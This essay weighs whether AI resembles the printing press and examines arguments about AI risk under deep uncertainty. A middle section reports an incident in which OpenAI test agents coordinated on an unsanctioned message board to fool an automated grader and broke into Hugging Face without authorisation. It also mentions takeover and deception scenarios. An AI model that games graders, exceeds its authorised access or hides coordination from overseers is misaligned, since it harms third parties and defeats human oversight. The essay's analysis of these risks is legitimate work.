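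Palmer sometimes gives past media too much credit. She counts the Arab Spring among the great leaps in freedom, despite how it turned out. This doesn't undermine her argument, because she is warning against badly handled revolutions.

Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued in 2025 that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are "cultural and social technologies" and not "intelligent, autonomous agents". Farrell explains the phrase in *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?* (2025). As cultural technologies, the models pass on what people have already found out, like writing and libraries. They learn from human text and have no direct contact with the world, so they are worse than young children at discovering new causes and effects. As social technologies, they condense a mass of detail into something people can use,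 like markets and bureaucracies. A market price, for example, sums up what millions of buyers want. Five months after the original article, Farrell treated this as one of four useful ways to think about the models as cultural technologies, and deliberately left open which was right.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, compare AI with electricity and the internet. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and say that doing so requires no drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They reject technological determinism, the view that a technology has the same social effects whatever people decide. Before a new AI method can change much, somebody has to turn it into a product, and people and organisations have to change how they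 work. Each step takes time and gives people a chance to shape the result.

Some readers took "normal" to mean that there was nothing to worry about. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) replied that powerful technologies usually affect society in unpredictable ways, and that ideally they would have called the essay "AI as Technology". They pointed out that most observers were surprised when flattering chatbots harmed some users' mental health, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections with AI had not happened.

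Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan sound more urgent in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They call AI transformative and think that adapting to it will take dramatic institutional change. They sort people by how seriously they take AI's potential to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects, such as regulation and habit. Many AI executives, and some of the industry's strongest critics, take only the potential seriously, while people who want to protect existing professions and institutions take only the bottlenecks seriously. The "missing quadrant" is for people who take both seriously, though Kapoor and colleagues admit that it isn't quite empty. Someone in it would agree that clinical trials take years however quickly AI finds new drugs, and would ask how to make the trials faster. The 2025 essay rejected scenarios in which AI suddenly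 takes off, but Kapoor and colleagues now plan regular tests of whether AI can automate AI research, to get early warning of its effects.

Only Cowen says outright that AI will do more good than harm. A person could agree that AI is a cultural or normal technology and still be a pessimist. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect AI to bring the usual harms of new technology under capitalism, such as inequality.

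Printing turned out well partly because people decided what to print, had generations to adapt, lived to correct their mistakes and used books to think better. Its record is a weaker guide to AI if AI differs in these ways.

### Does AI act by itself?

Printing presses printed only what someone had set in type. When print or radio did harm, somebody was using it, and other people could try to stop them.

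In his 2023 reply to Cowen, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, agreed with him about the printing press and almost every other invention of the past 10,000 years, and was even willing to apply Cowen's reasoning to the chatbots of the time. His main objection was that AI is more than a tool, because it also brings an intelligence that will exceed ours in strength and speed. He considered this a different danger from Hitler or Mao using a press. He argued that people will give very capable systems ambitious goals, and that taking control is a good way to achieve most such goals. He also argued that systems that are faster and cleverer than people, and easy to copy, will be able to take control.

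The step about taking control is the most open to doubt, because a system might pursue a goal without doing so. In 2023 the case for this step was mostly theoretical. Since then, AI companies have built agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks without anyone approving each action.

In July 2026, agents built by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had been testing them on cybersecurity problems, some of them impossible, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents worked together to cheat, and the attack became part of their research into fooling the automated grader. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, wrote the main outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which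 found that the agents had coordinated on a message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned.

OpenAI called this the "first known case of an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization", according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 smaller incidents in which agents from the major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

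*Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) objects to calling the agents rogue. OpenAI's managers set the goals and the safeguards, and loosened the rules for some of the work. Staff noticed forbidden internet access in late May, and in July they restarted the tests two days after an alert about a serious compromise. OpenAI shut the models down in late July, and Nguyen and colleagues see no evidence that the agents were beyond control. Gary Marcus, in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (2026), and the neuroscientist Anil Seth object to a viral description of the agents as a series of civilisations, though Seth agrees that the agents did unexpectedly bad things.

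Nguyen and colleagues are right that people were responsible for the attack, but the agents carried it out, and no person had picked the target. In this respect the agents differ from print, even if they have no mind or will of their own. But this doesn't show that people can't control AI, since OpenAI switched the agents off.

How reassuring this is depends on whether people notice a problem in time and understand it. OpenAI took about two months to notice one. METR's investigators had to rely heavily on one of the models that had taken part in the hacking, and said they might not have noticed if it had lied to them.

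Farrell and his co-authors could reply that markets and bureaucracies also do things nobody intended. A bank run, for example, can ruin a sound bank although no depositor wants that. This comparison is closer than the one with print, and less comforting. But a bank run is made up of people, each of whom could decide to leave their money in the bank.

Palmer's essay contains a smaller example of the same difference. GPT-3.5 wrote her a speech in favour of taking the vote away from the poor, but GPT-4 refused until she told it that the speech was for a villain in a play. She is pleased by the refusal, with some reason. But an AI system that can refuse bad instructions, as a printing press cannot, might also refuse good ones.

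### How fast does it spread?

Print did little for most Europeans in its first fifty years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades too, based partly on the history of electricity. Productivity gains took nearly forty years to appear after Edison's first power station, because owners first had to rebuild their factories around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor also give little weight to the finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, since their use amounted to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

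In *My AI Opinions* (2026), the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander thinks that AI has so far spread faster than the personal computer in nearly every way. He gives the example of revenue, which has grown faster at AI companies than it did at computer companies at the same stage. He still expects a delay between when AI could do 90% of knowledge work and when it actually does half of it. He gives a 25% chance that the delay will be under three years and a 50% chance that it will be under ten. So he mainly disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about whether ten years would be enough, and all three expect AI to have its effects much sooner than print did.

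Slow adoption may not protect anyone from dangers that arise before the public can use a system. Narayanan and Kapoor say that risks come from deploying AI, not developing it, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test. One could answer that a company deploys an agent as soon as it lets it run with a route to the internet. But under that definition, deployment can begin before customers, regulators or professional bodies have a chance to slow it down, and they are the bottlenecks that were supposed to give society time.

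Palmer accepts that the AI revolution will be faster, but replies that people now understand safety nets, which Gutenberg's contemporaries did not. Safety nets would certainly help translators and actors, but they are no use against a break-in, and governments may take years to agree on them.

A faster change would have one advantage over the print revolution. Many of print's worst harms fell on people who died long before its largest benefits arrived. If AI brings its harms and benefits within thirty years, more of the people who face the dangers will also receive the benefits.

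### Does it replace human thought or extend it?

A book carries one person's thoughts to another, who still has to do the thinking. Palmer expects AI to extend thought in a similar way. Accountants adopted the spreadsheet, which did weeks of their work in seconds, and went on to do more. She imagines students directing three filmed versions of a Shakespeare scene where they would once have written an essay.

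But a tool that extends human ability can improve until the human adds nothing. For some years after computers began beating world champions at chess, a strong player working with a computer could beat a computer alone, but now the player's input mostly makes the computer's play worse.

In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, Dean Ball worries that the same could happen to whole companies. He imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate money better than human competitors can, even when those competitors use AI. If human managers only slow the business down, competition gives them a strong reason to stop managing. If this happened across the economy, the market might come to serve the demands of machines at least as much as those of people, without any system seizing power or disobeying anyone. Ball doesn't want this outcome.

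Narayanan himself has described something similar. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an interview in which he seemed to picture chief executives handing most of their big decisions to AI, and asks whether that is "normal". One possible answer is that executives could still overrule the AI, as kings could overrule their ministers, though kings who stopped paying attention often lost that power.

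How close AI is to replacing human thought depends on the task. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The news prompted Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, to write that AI could soon far outperform the best humans in nearly every field, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. But when Kapoor and colleagues asked agents to do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. Kapoor's team sees a growing gap between tasks where success is easy to check, such as mathematical proofs, and tasks where it isn't.

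Mathematical discoveries by AI count somewhat against the view that models only pass on human knowledge, but they don't refute it. Mathematicians don't need to experiment on the physical world, and Farrell accepts that combining existing ideas in new ways can achieve a lot. The Hugging Face agents are harder for him to explain, because they found out how the grader worked by trying things and sharing the results, which is a crude form of experiment. An agent that can use tools and communicate with other agents does more than store text, so the comparison with libraries may fit language models but not the systems companies now build from them.

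### Can people undo their mistakes?

AI is very like print in one way. A company cannot recall a model from the people who have downloaded it, just as an archbishop could not recall every copy of a book once it had sold. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available for similar reasons. They want society to invest in resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

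Societies recovered from the worst uses of print and radio. Courts stopped trying witches, and a new Rwandan government used radio to reconcile people. None of this helped the dead, but enough people survived to see what had gone wrong. Societies will probably be able to recover from most harms from AI too. A school can drop a bad AI tutor, and a company can improve its security after an attack.

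An existential catastrophe is different because recovery would be impossible. Wang warned that past a certain point, people could lose control of AI that improves itself, though he also strongly believes a good future is possible if the industry changes course. Ajeya Cotra, who helped write METR's report, said the Hugging Face incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She was not sure there would be another warning before it was too late.

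Cotra's "halfway" is a judgement, because no scale exists for rating an attack that OpenAI ended by switching off the agents. The important difference from earlier media is that researchers who have studied these systems think an unrecoverable mistake is possible, whereas nobody in 1450 had good reason to think that printing would wipe out humanity.

### Nobody looks back from a society that ended

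Cicero tells a story about Diagoras, a Greek known for his atheism. A friend showed him the pictures that grateful sailors had put up after praying to the gods and surviving storms. Diagoras answered that there were no pictures of the people who had drowned.

The claim that people would choose past technologies again has the same weakness, survivorship bias. If a hundred societies on separate planets each invented the same dangerous technology and it destroyed thirty of them, historians in the other seventy could all truthfully write that no technology had ever ended their society, just as they would if the technology had been perfectly safe.

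Yglesias (2026) reports in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* that Cowen challenged people who worry about AI to make predictions that investors could use. Yglesias replies that they have mostly advised buying, because they expect AI to become extremely powerful whether or not it kills anyone, and that "buy Nvidia" paid off well. Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will end, so investors who think the risk is 5% may hold the same shares as investors who think it is near zero.

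The past has some value as evidence, even though only survivors can look back on it. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a man who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. The man couldn't have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose. Similarly, our survival may be some evidence that past technologies were fairly safe, though philosophers disagree about how strong that evidence is.

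Near misses are better evidence, because people survive to record them. If new media had often come close to destroying the societies that adopted them, there would be records of many societies that lost most of their people and barely recovered. The worst events that historians can connect with print, such as the Thirty Years War, were terrible but nowhere near that bad. So the record gives good grounds for thinking print was never an existential danger. It can't show that AI is equally safe unless AI is dangerous only in the ways print was.

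### Past inventions or successor species?

Using past cases to estimate how AI will go requires choosing a group of them, which statisticians call a reference class. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), Alexander shows how much the estimate depends on this choice. None of a hundred major inventions since agriculture has wiped out humanity, so the extinction rate for inventions is about 0%. But about a dozen times, he says, a human-like species gave rise to a more intelligent successor, as *Homo habilis* did to *Homo erectus*, and each time the successor wiped out its predecessor, so the rate for that group is about 100%.

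Alexander believes neither figure and puts the risk of human extinction from AI at 33%. He calls the exchange "reference class tennis", a term from the rationalist forum LessWrong, because each side can keep answering the other with a new set of cases.

Even without survivorship bias, a hundred safe inventions don't imply that the next one carries zero risk. Laplace's rule, a standard way of estimating the chance of something that has never happened, would put that risk at 1 in 102, or about 1%. Most of the hundred inventions, such as the wheel and the telescope, also had no way of killing everyone, so counting them as successful tests of dangerous technology makes the record seem longer than it is.

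The successor species are an even worse guide. Many of them probably evolved gradually from their predecessors, and some species coexisted for very long periods. No earlier species designed or tested its successor, or could switch it off. Unlike the list of inventions, though, Alexander's dozen cases show that being less intelligent than one's neighbours has often gone badly.

The relevance of the comparison with earlier media depends on whether AI will become more intelligent than people in a way that matters. Alexander argues in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026) that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will surpass us. The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that intelligence isn't a single quantity extending from animals to people to machines. Every intelligent system is good at some problems and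 bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. That is a good reason to doubt that any system will know everything, but a weaker reason to feel safe, because people drove many animals to extinction despite being worse than them at running, smelling and seeing in the dark.

A person who can't decide between the two classes might give some weight to each. Suppose she thinks it 80% likely that AI belongs with the inventions, where she puts the risk at 1%, and 20% likely that it belongs with the successors, where she cuts the risk to 50% because of the differences just described. Her overall estimate is then about 11%, and nearly all of it comes from the 20% chance that AI belongs with the successors. Further research on printing would hardly change that estimate, but finding out whether AI systems will pursue goals of their own and whether people can keep control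 of them could change it a lot.

### Optimism about AI that people control

The history of media can't settle whether AI is like print, because anyone who uses print as evidence must already think that AI will remain something people use. Cowen and Mowshowitz disagree about that.

The comparison is more useful for asking how things will go if people stay in control of AI. In that case, the record of earlier media gives good reason to be optimistic about the long run, because people found far more good uses than bad ones for cheap books and fast news. It also gives reason to expect large harms that nobody has thought of, and to care a lot about which people are in control, as the Nazi takeover of German radio in 1933 shows.

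Two people can agree about the history of printing and still disagree about whether to be hopeful about transformative AI. Suppose both conclude from that history that AI under human control has an 80% chance of doing more good than harm, but one thinks there is an 85% chance that people will keep control of it and the other thinks there is only a 40% chance. If they treat losing control as a disaster, the first gives a good outcome a 68% chance and the second gives it 32%.

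## Does deep uncertainty make the question moot?

The 85% and the 40% in that example are invented. Tyler Cowen thinks real estimates of AI's long-run dangers are hardly better, because nobody can foresee where a radically new technology will lead. He calls this position radical agnosticism. If he is right, nobody arguing about whether AI will turn out well can know the answer.

### Cowen's argument

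In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, Cowen reasons roughly as follows:

1. Nobody at the start of printing or the fossil fuel era had much idea of the changes to come. People can predict the short-term effects of such technologies, though imperfectly, but nobody is good at predicting the medium or long term.
2. AI is another technology of this kind, so every specific scenario for its long-run effects is unlikely.
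3. People who keep arguing about these scenarios talk themselves into an "illusion of predictability". They also become gloomier, because it is easier to describe how everything gets destroyed than how a future society would hold together.
4. So the right response to a detailed argument that AI will kill everyone is to decline to argue on those terms.

The history of printing mostly supports the first step, since people foresaw the press's direct effects but missed most of the indirect ones. Cowen still supports work on alignment and has funded some of it through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures. But he calls existential risk from AI "a distant possibility, just like every other future", and thinks society should go ahead with AI.

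Cowen has since made some definite forecasts. In May 2026 he told a New York conference that AI "will not bring mass unemployment" but will change most jobs, according to Fortune (2026). In August he answered "Not much" when a friend asked what could stop or significantly slow AI's advance. His agnosticism allows short-term predictions, but a forecast of no mass unemployment has to cover more than a year or two to be very useful, and in 2023 he said nobody could predict even the medium term well.

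Cowen has also begun to look for evidence in what people worried about AI do with their money. At a conference in 2024, several of them told him that the end would come as a complete surprise, because a very capable AI would deceive everyone. He replied in *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024) that they were predicting that their own arguments would fail to persuade people, because if the arguments persuaded even some investors, markets would fall at least partly in advance.

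In *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), Cowen advises people worried about AI to spend 5,000 or 10,000 dollars a year on put options, which pay out if share prices fall far enough. The journalist Tom Chivers had objected that AI will probably make the economy boom, and that nobody can spend their winnings if it kills everyone. Cowen answers that many of the bad scenarios include a frightening period before the end, when the options would pay. He doesn't count owning shares in AI companies, because a person can be wrong about AI and still earn a normal return on them. Hardly any of the worried people buy the options, and he suspects that deep down they sense "it really won't be that bad after all".

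Some worriers may indeed believe less than they profess, but their investments are evidence about their state of mind, and only very indirectly about AI. Cowen also can't easily take reassurance from calm markets if he thinks nobody can foresee AI's long-run effects, since that includes investors.

Hindustan Times' *You can't trade your way through the AI apocalypse* explains the difficulty using economists' distinction between risk, which has measurable probabilities, and uncertainty, which doesn't. Traders can price some of AI's milder dangers. Fear of AI-enabled hacking has helped shares of CrowdStrike, a security company, more than double in six months. But insurers don't know what to charge for the stranger dangers, and a body that writes standard policies for the industry has issued a template that excludes many claims for damage caused by generative AI.

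### The safe uncertainty fallacy

In his reply, *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander argues that Cowen commits the fallacy in the title, which is to conclude that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain.

Alexander imagines that astronomers spot an alien starship a hundred miles long, heading for Earth. Nobody would know what would happen, and that uncertainty wouldn't comfort anyone. Cowen never says that AI will certainly be fine, but he does say that the risk shouldn't impress people very much, and uncertainty alone can't justify that claim.

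Alexander looks for a better version of the argument and rejects three candidates. One relies on a base rate, which is how often something has happened in the past. Hardly anything has ever threatened to wipe out humanity, so perhaps we should assume that AI won't either, without strong evidence otherwise. But we have no record of alien starships or of AI smarter than people, so this argument only leads back to the dispute over reference classes.

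Another candidate is to count the possible outcomes. If AI could turn out in a hundred ways and only one of them is extinction, the chance of extinction might seem to be 1%. Alexander points out that this reasoning would apply equally well to the starship. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries, traders in need of uranium or colonists on their way to Venus, and anyone who thought of another hundred possibilities could halve the estimated danger.

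Counting scenarios fails because some are much broader than others. Suppose someone is about to draw a card from an ordinary pack, and you list the possible results as each of the 26 black cards, plus "a red card". If you treat these 27 scenarios as equally likely, you give a red card a chance of about 4%, when the true figure is 50%.

The same mistake is possible even when the scenarios are equally likely. In a list of 100 detailed futures with AI, each with a 1% chance, every one is unlikely, as Cowen says. But if two of them end in human extinction, the chance of extinction is 2%, and if forty do, it is 40%. So Cowen's second step could be true whether the danger is small or enormous. We also can't infer the chance of a good outcome from it, because a good outcome could come about in many ways too.

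The last candidate is a rule that people should treat a danger as zero until somebody proves it exists. Alexander compares this to some doctors' claim in early 2020 that there was "no evidence" that the new coronavirus could spread between people. Nobody had done the studies yet, so there was no evidence that it couldn't spread either.

But Alexander's own advice is to give a statement a 50% chance if you are totally uncertain about it. Someone who knew nothing about AI would then give 50% each to extinction, a world much like today's and universal wealth, which adds up to 150%. The rule fails for the same reason as counting, because the answer depends on how you divide up the possibilities. Alexander doesn't apply it to AI, where his 33% comes from having thought about the question a lot. He is right to ask what Cowen means by a "distant possibility", since 1% and 33% would call for very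 different responses.

### Disasters that don't depend on the details

Zvi Mowshowitz also objects that his fear never depended on a specific scenario. He thinks a superintelligence will probably end up in control of the future by one route or another, and that most of the outcomes after that are terrible. A critic could reject many of the details in any story he tells about this without much affecting the conclusion.

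Chess is the usual example of such a prediction. A spectator who can't guess any of a grandmaster's moves can still predict that the grandmaster will beat a beginner. Mowshowitz gives a historical example in response to Cowen's remarks about fire. Someone who watched early humans learn to use fire could not have foreseen the steam engine, but might have predicted that humans would harness more of nature, spread across the Earth and destroy much of what other animals depended on.

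This is a good answer to Cowen's second step, but the chess prediction works only because the grandmaster is trying to win. A superintelligence might have no wish to compete with people, or people might keep control of it. Evidence such as the attack on Hugging Face bears on these broad questions about AI's goals and human oversight, even though nobody can foresee the details.

Mowshowitz also claims that real agnosticism should make people pessimistic, because most possible arrangements of matter, and most possible minds, contain nothing that people value. This is the counting argument again, now used to support fear. But developers train a mind on human writing and try to keep the versions that behave well, rather than choosing one at random from all the possible ones. They may fail, but the number of hostile minds that could exist doesn't show how likely developers are to build one.

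### Is a made-up number worse than none?

The best defence of Cowen is that an invented probability can mislead people more than an admission of ignorance. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 27% sounds as though they have worked it out, when saying "I don't know" would have shown how little to rely on them.

The philosopher Carissa Véliz, interviewed in The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), says that predictions about AI are "all over the place because we are clueless". In 2023, nine expert forecasters gave a 30.5% chance that AI would kill most of humanity by 2200. A study of other experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, reported a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The first figure is eighty times the second. This exaggerates the disagreement, since the questions covered different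 disasters and periods, but the gap is still very large.

Yet Véliz also thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth. If people were really clueless, she would have no reason to prefer an estimate of 0.38% to one of 30.5%.

Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* calls it "bullshitting and spitballing" when AI researchers announce their personal odds of extinction. It adds that most of them know very little about the fields from which they expect the disaster to come. The journalist Derek Thompson complains more mildly that discussion of AI is full of science fiction because there is so little good official data. Economists have struggled even to establish how AI is affecting employment now.

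Invented probabilities are most dangerous when people multiply them by enormous stakes. A 1% chance of killing 8 billion people means 80 million expected deaths, while a 0.01% chance means 800,000. If nobody can tell which probability is closer to the truth, either total is more precise than the evidence justifies.

*A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* accepts this kind of calculation for pandemics but rejects it for existential risk from AI. It cites a 2019 report that warned of a respiratory disease killing 50 to 80 million people and put the cost of adequate preparation in most countries at one or two dollars per person a year. There is good reason to treat the two cases differently, because pandemics have happened often enough for researchers to estimate how often to expect one, while there is no record of what happens after people build a superintelligence.

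But people still have to make decisions when they don't have good numbers. The Irish Times asks whether it makes sense to pay into a pension if AI might kill everyone by 2030. If a saver thinks the chance of that is 10%, her pension is worth about 90% of what it would otherwise be. If the chance is 0.38%, it is worth more than 99%. She should keep paying in either way, so she doesn't need to know which figure is right. A government deciding how much to spend on AI safety does need to know, because it might reasonably spend very different amounts at 0.38% and at 30%.

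Giving a range is often more honest than giving a single number or refusing to give one. A person who puts the risk between 1% and 30% admits to knowing very little, but also denies that the danger is close to zero. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* asks whether philosophers who confidently dismiss AI risk think that it is negligible, or think that people should ignore it even though it isn't. A radical agnostic can't say the risk is negligible, because that would be a confident estimate. Saying that people should ignore it anyway requires an argument about values, which uncertainty can't supply.

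Agnosticism is also a good reason to do more research. Alexander (2026) points out in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that 72% of the researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey thought AI safety research should have a higher priority. Cowen might well agree, given the work he has funded.

### Why fears are easier to construct than hopes

In his third step, Cowen argues that thinking about the future makes people gloomy because the case for destruction is so easy to state ("boom!"). The economist Robin Hanson similarly writes, in a 2026 essay on modern worries, that good outcomes often need many things to go well, while one thing going wrong is often enough for a bad outcome.

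Suppose a good future with AI depends on ten steps, such as developers making their systems safe, their rivals doing the same, and governments stopping criminals from misusing them. If each step has a 90% chance of success and none affects the others, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The chance that at least one fails is about 65%, so a person who is confident about every step should still expect a failure somewhere.

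The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. If all ten steps depend on the same thing, such as whether governments take the problem seriously, they may succeed or fail together, and the chance that all ten succeed could be as high as 90%. That chance is also about 90% if people can notice a failed step and retry it once with the same odds, because each step then has a 99% chance of success.

The asymmetry is real when a good outcome needs many parts to work at once and nobody can repair a failure, as in a rocket launch, but it is a bias when people imagine the failures in detail and leave out everyone who would try to fix them. The ten steps describe AI fairly if nobody could recover from the first serious mistake. They are misleading if people could fix most mistakes, as they can a bad software update.

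Hanson thinks that people's hopes and fears about their own lives tomorrow are about equally large, but that fears grow faster as people look further ahead and at more of society. Someone who knows about more technologies and institutions can imagine more worrying stories, even without understanding any of them well. He considers fear of AI close to an extreme case, because people have imagined so many harms and seen so few. The Hugging Face attack is one harm that people had warned about, though it did far less damage than the disasters they fear most.

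Disasters can need many steps too. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, worries about "recipes for ruin", by which he means cheap and simple instructions that would let almost anyone destroy the world. Nobody knows of such a recipe, but a superintelligence might discover one. Nielsen lists four things that could prevent a catastrophe of this kind:

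- No such recipe exists.
- Recipes exist, but a superintelligence can't find them.
- Safeguards on the AI stop people from learning them.
- Nobody who learns one is willing and able to use it.

Any one of these would be enough, so a disaster requires all four to fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance of disaster is about 6%. At 90% each, it is about 66%. Nielsen has strong doubts about all four. He also regards recipes for ruin as only one danger among many. With ten independent dangers of 6% each, the chance that at least one happens is nearly one in two.

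Nielsen's answer to people who find recipes for ruin inconceivable also weakens Cowen's example of fire. He writes that if the atmosphere had contained much more oxygen, fire might have come close to being such a recipe. Humanity may have been right to go ahead with fire, but it also seems to have been lucky.

People have predicted many catastrophes that never happened. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming, and concludes that "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply". It notes that such fears weren't common at the start of the Industrial Revolution. When Benjamin Franklin saw an early hot-air balloon, he realised that people would one day fight from the air, and hoped this would convince rulers that war was foolish.

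Nielsen grew up with several of the fears on Palladium's list, and later decided that pessimism often contains a kind of hubris, because it's easy to confuse "I don't know of a solution" with "there is no solution". In the 1970s and 1980s many people expected population growth to end in disaster, but contraception, the growth of cities and better food production averted most of the danger.

These cases give people who fear AI good reason to ask what they have left out. But some of the fears on such lists helped to prevent the disaster. The hole in the ozone layer, for example, was a real danger that governments largely addressed through the Montreal Protocol. Palladium also accepts that each prediction has to be judged on its own reasoning. A history of exaggerated fears may lower a person's estimate of the danger, but they can't use it to work out which fear is justified.

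People can also imagine good outcomes from AI, which is why investors are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on it. Hanson accepts that these investments reveal great hopes, even though most of what people publish about AI is fearful.

Investors' hope about AI is a fair reply to the idea that pessimism dominates because hope is hard to construct. But investors hope mainly for profit, so their optimism isn't strong evidence that AI will be good for humanity. A company could make its shareholders rich by replacing workers who never find another decent job.

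### Why warnings about AI stay vague

Fears about AI are often abstract, and critics understandably complain about it. Nielsen heard one AI investor object that doomers never describe in convincing detail how things would go wrong. Nielsen explains the lack of detail with three "persuasion paradoxes":

1. The most direct way to show that a catastrophe is possible is to describe exactly how to cause one, but a convincing description would itself create the danger. Someone could prove that cheap antimatter bombs are possible by publishing instructions for making them.
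2. A strong enough argument that a catastrophe is coming will probably lead people to prevent it. If somebody in the early 1940s had convincingly shown that a nuclear weapon would set fire to the atmosphere, governments would have been much less likely to build one.
3. If people can describe a route to catastrophe in detail, following it doesn't require superhuman intelligence. The routes that only a superintelligence could find are exactly the ones that nobody can describe yet.

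The third paradox has limits, because a superintelligence would still have to obey the laws of physics. But it explains why a demand for a detailed scenario may be impossible to meet even if the danger is real.

The second also partly answers Cowen's argument about markets. If worriers convinced enough investors to make prices fall, they would probably also convince governments and AI companies, and the danger might then shrink. So a person could expect prices to hold steady either because the worriers will convince too few people or because they will convince enough to reduce the danger.

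A crank could give the same excuses for being vague, and Nielsen admits that the paradoxes would hold even if the fear of AI were "total baloney". They show that vagueness is poor evidence against the danger, but they are not evidence that the danger is real. He thinks the current arguments on both sides are weak, and that many people therefore choose a position based on their friends, feelings or interests.

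*How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) contrasts warnings about superintelligence with the warning about nuclear weapons that the physicists Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein gave President Roosevelt. Szilard and Einstein could explain which materials would undergo fission and why a chain reaction would follow. Researchers can't yet explain in similar detail how superintelligence would cause a catastrophe, but they can test the general claims behind the fear, such as whether AI systems deceive the people who monitor them. They can do this without publishing instructions for a catastrophe.

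### Hope and fear both need uncertainty

Hope and fear may still be appropriate even if Cowen is right about how little anyone can foresee, because both require an outcome that is possible but not certain.

Cowen calls extinction a distant possibility, which is enough to make fear of it fitting unless he means that it is so remote that a sensible person can rule it out. But ruling it out would be a confident prediction, which would conflict with his agnosticism. His agnosticism also leaves just as much room for hope, since nobody can rule out a future in which AI cures most diseases.

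Uncertainty does make it harder to know how strong each feeling should be. In the rough model from earlier, a very good outcome counts for 10 points and a catastrophe for 100. Suppose a person gives the good outcome a 60% chance and the catastrophe anything from 1% to 30%. Her hope then has a strength of 6, while her fear could be anywhere from 1 to 30. She can't tell which should be stronger, but both are fitting across the whole range.

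Radical agnosticism undermines optimism and pessimism more than hope and fear, because optimism and pessimism are forecasts. Even if nobody should be confident that AI will go well or badly, it doesn't follow that people should feel nothing about it or that all policies are equally good.

### What follows from rough odds

People can reason carefully about what to do even when they have only rough probabilities. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks when people should launch a superintelligence that might kill them all. He compares the launch to risky surgery for a fatal disease, because everyone alive today will otherwise die, and about 170,000 people die every day. Critics of AI often compare it to Russian roulette.

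He begins with a choice between launching immediately and never launching. Without superintelligence, he assumes, people have an average of 40 years left to live. With it, medicine could hold everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

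(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

That number depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would fall to 33%, which is also Alexander's estimate of the chance of extinction. Someone who accepted his estimate would expect an enormous gain under the 1,400-year assumption but would roughly break even under the 20-year one. If life after superintelligence were also twice as good, the highest acceptable risk would rise to 67%.

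In reality, people can wait and make the technology safer, so Bostrom builds a second model in which the risk of catastrophe falls by a fixed proportion each year while people go on dying of other causes. The table shows the best delay when safety research reduces the risk by 10% a year. The last column discounts each later year of life by 3%, for people who care less about the distant future.

| Risk if launched now | Best delay without discounting | Best delay with discounting |
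|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 95% | 15.5 years | 17.4 years |

In the second row, for example, waiting a year lowers the risk from 20% to 18%. But each person also has about a 2.5% chance of dying of something else during that year, and so of losing an 80% chance of a very long life. That expected loss is about two percentage points, which cancels the gain from waiting, so a long wait isn't worthwhile. When the risk is 50%, a year's work lowers it by five points, and waiting is much more worthwhile.

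*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* finds that both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch, because fast progress soon makes the technology safe enough and slow progress leaves little to gain by waiting. A change in values can also reverse the advice. When the risk is 50% and research never reduces it, the model's optimal choice is to launch at once if the future is not discounted, and never to launch if it is.

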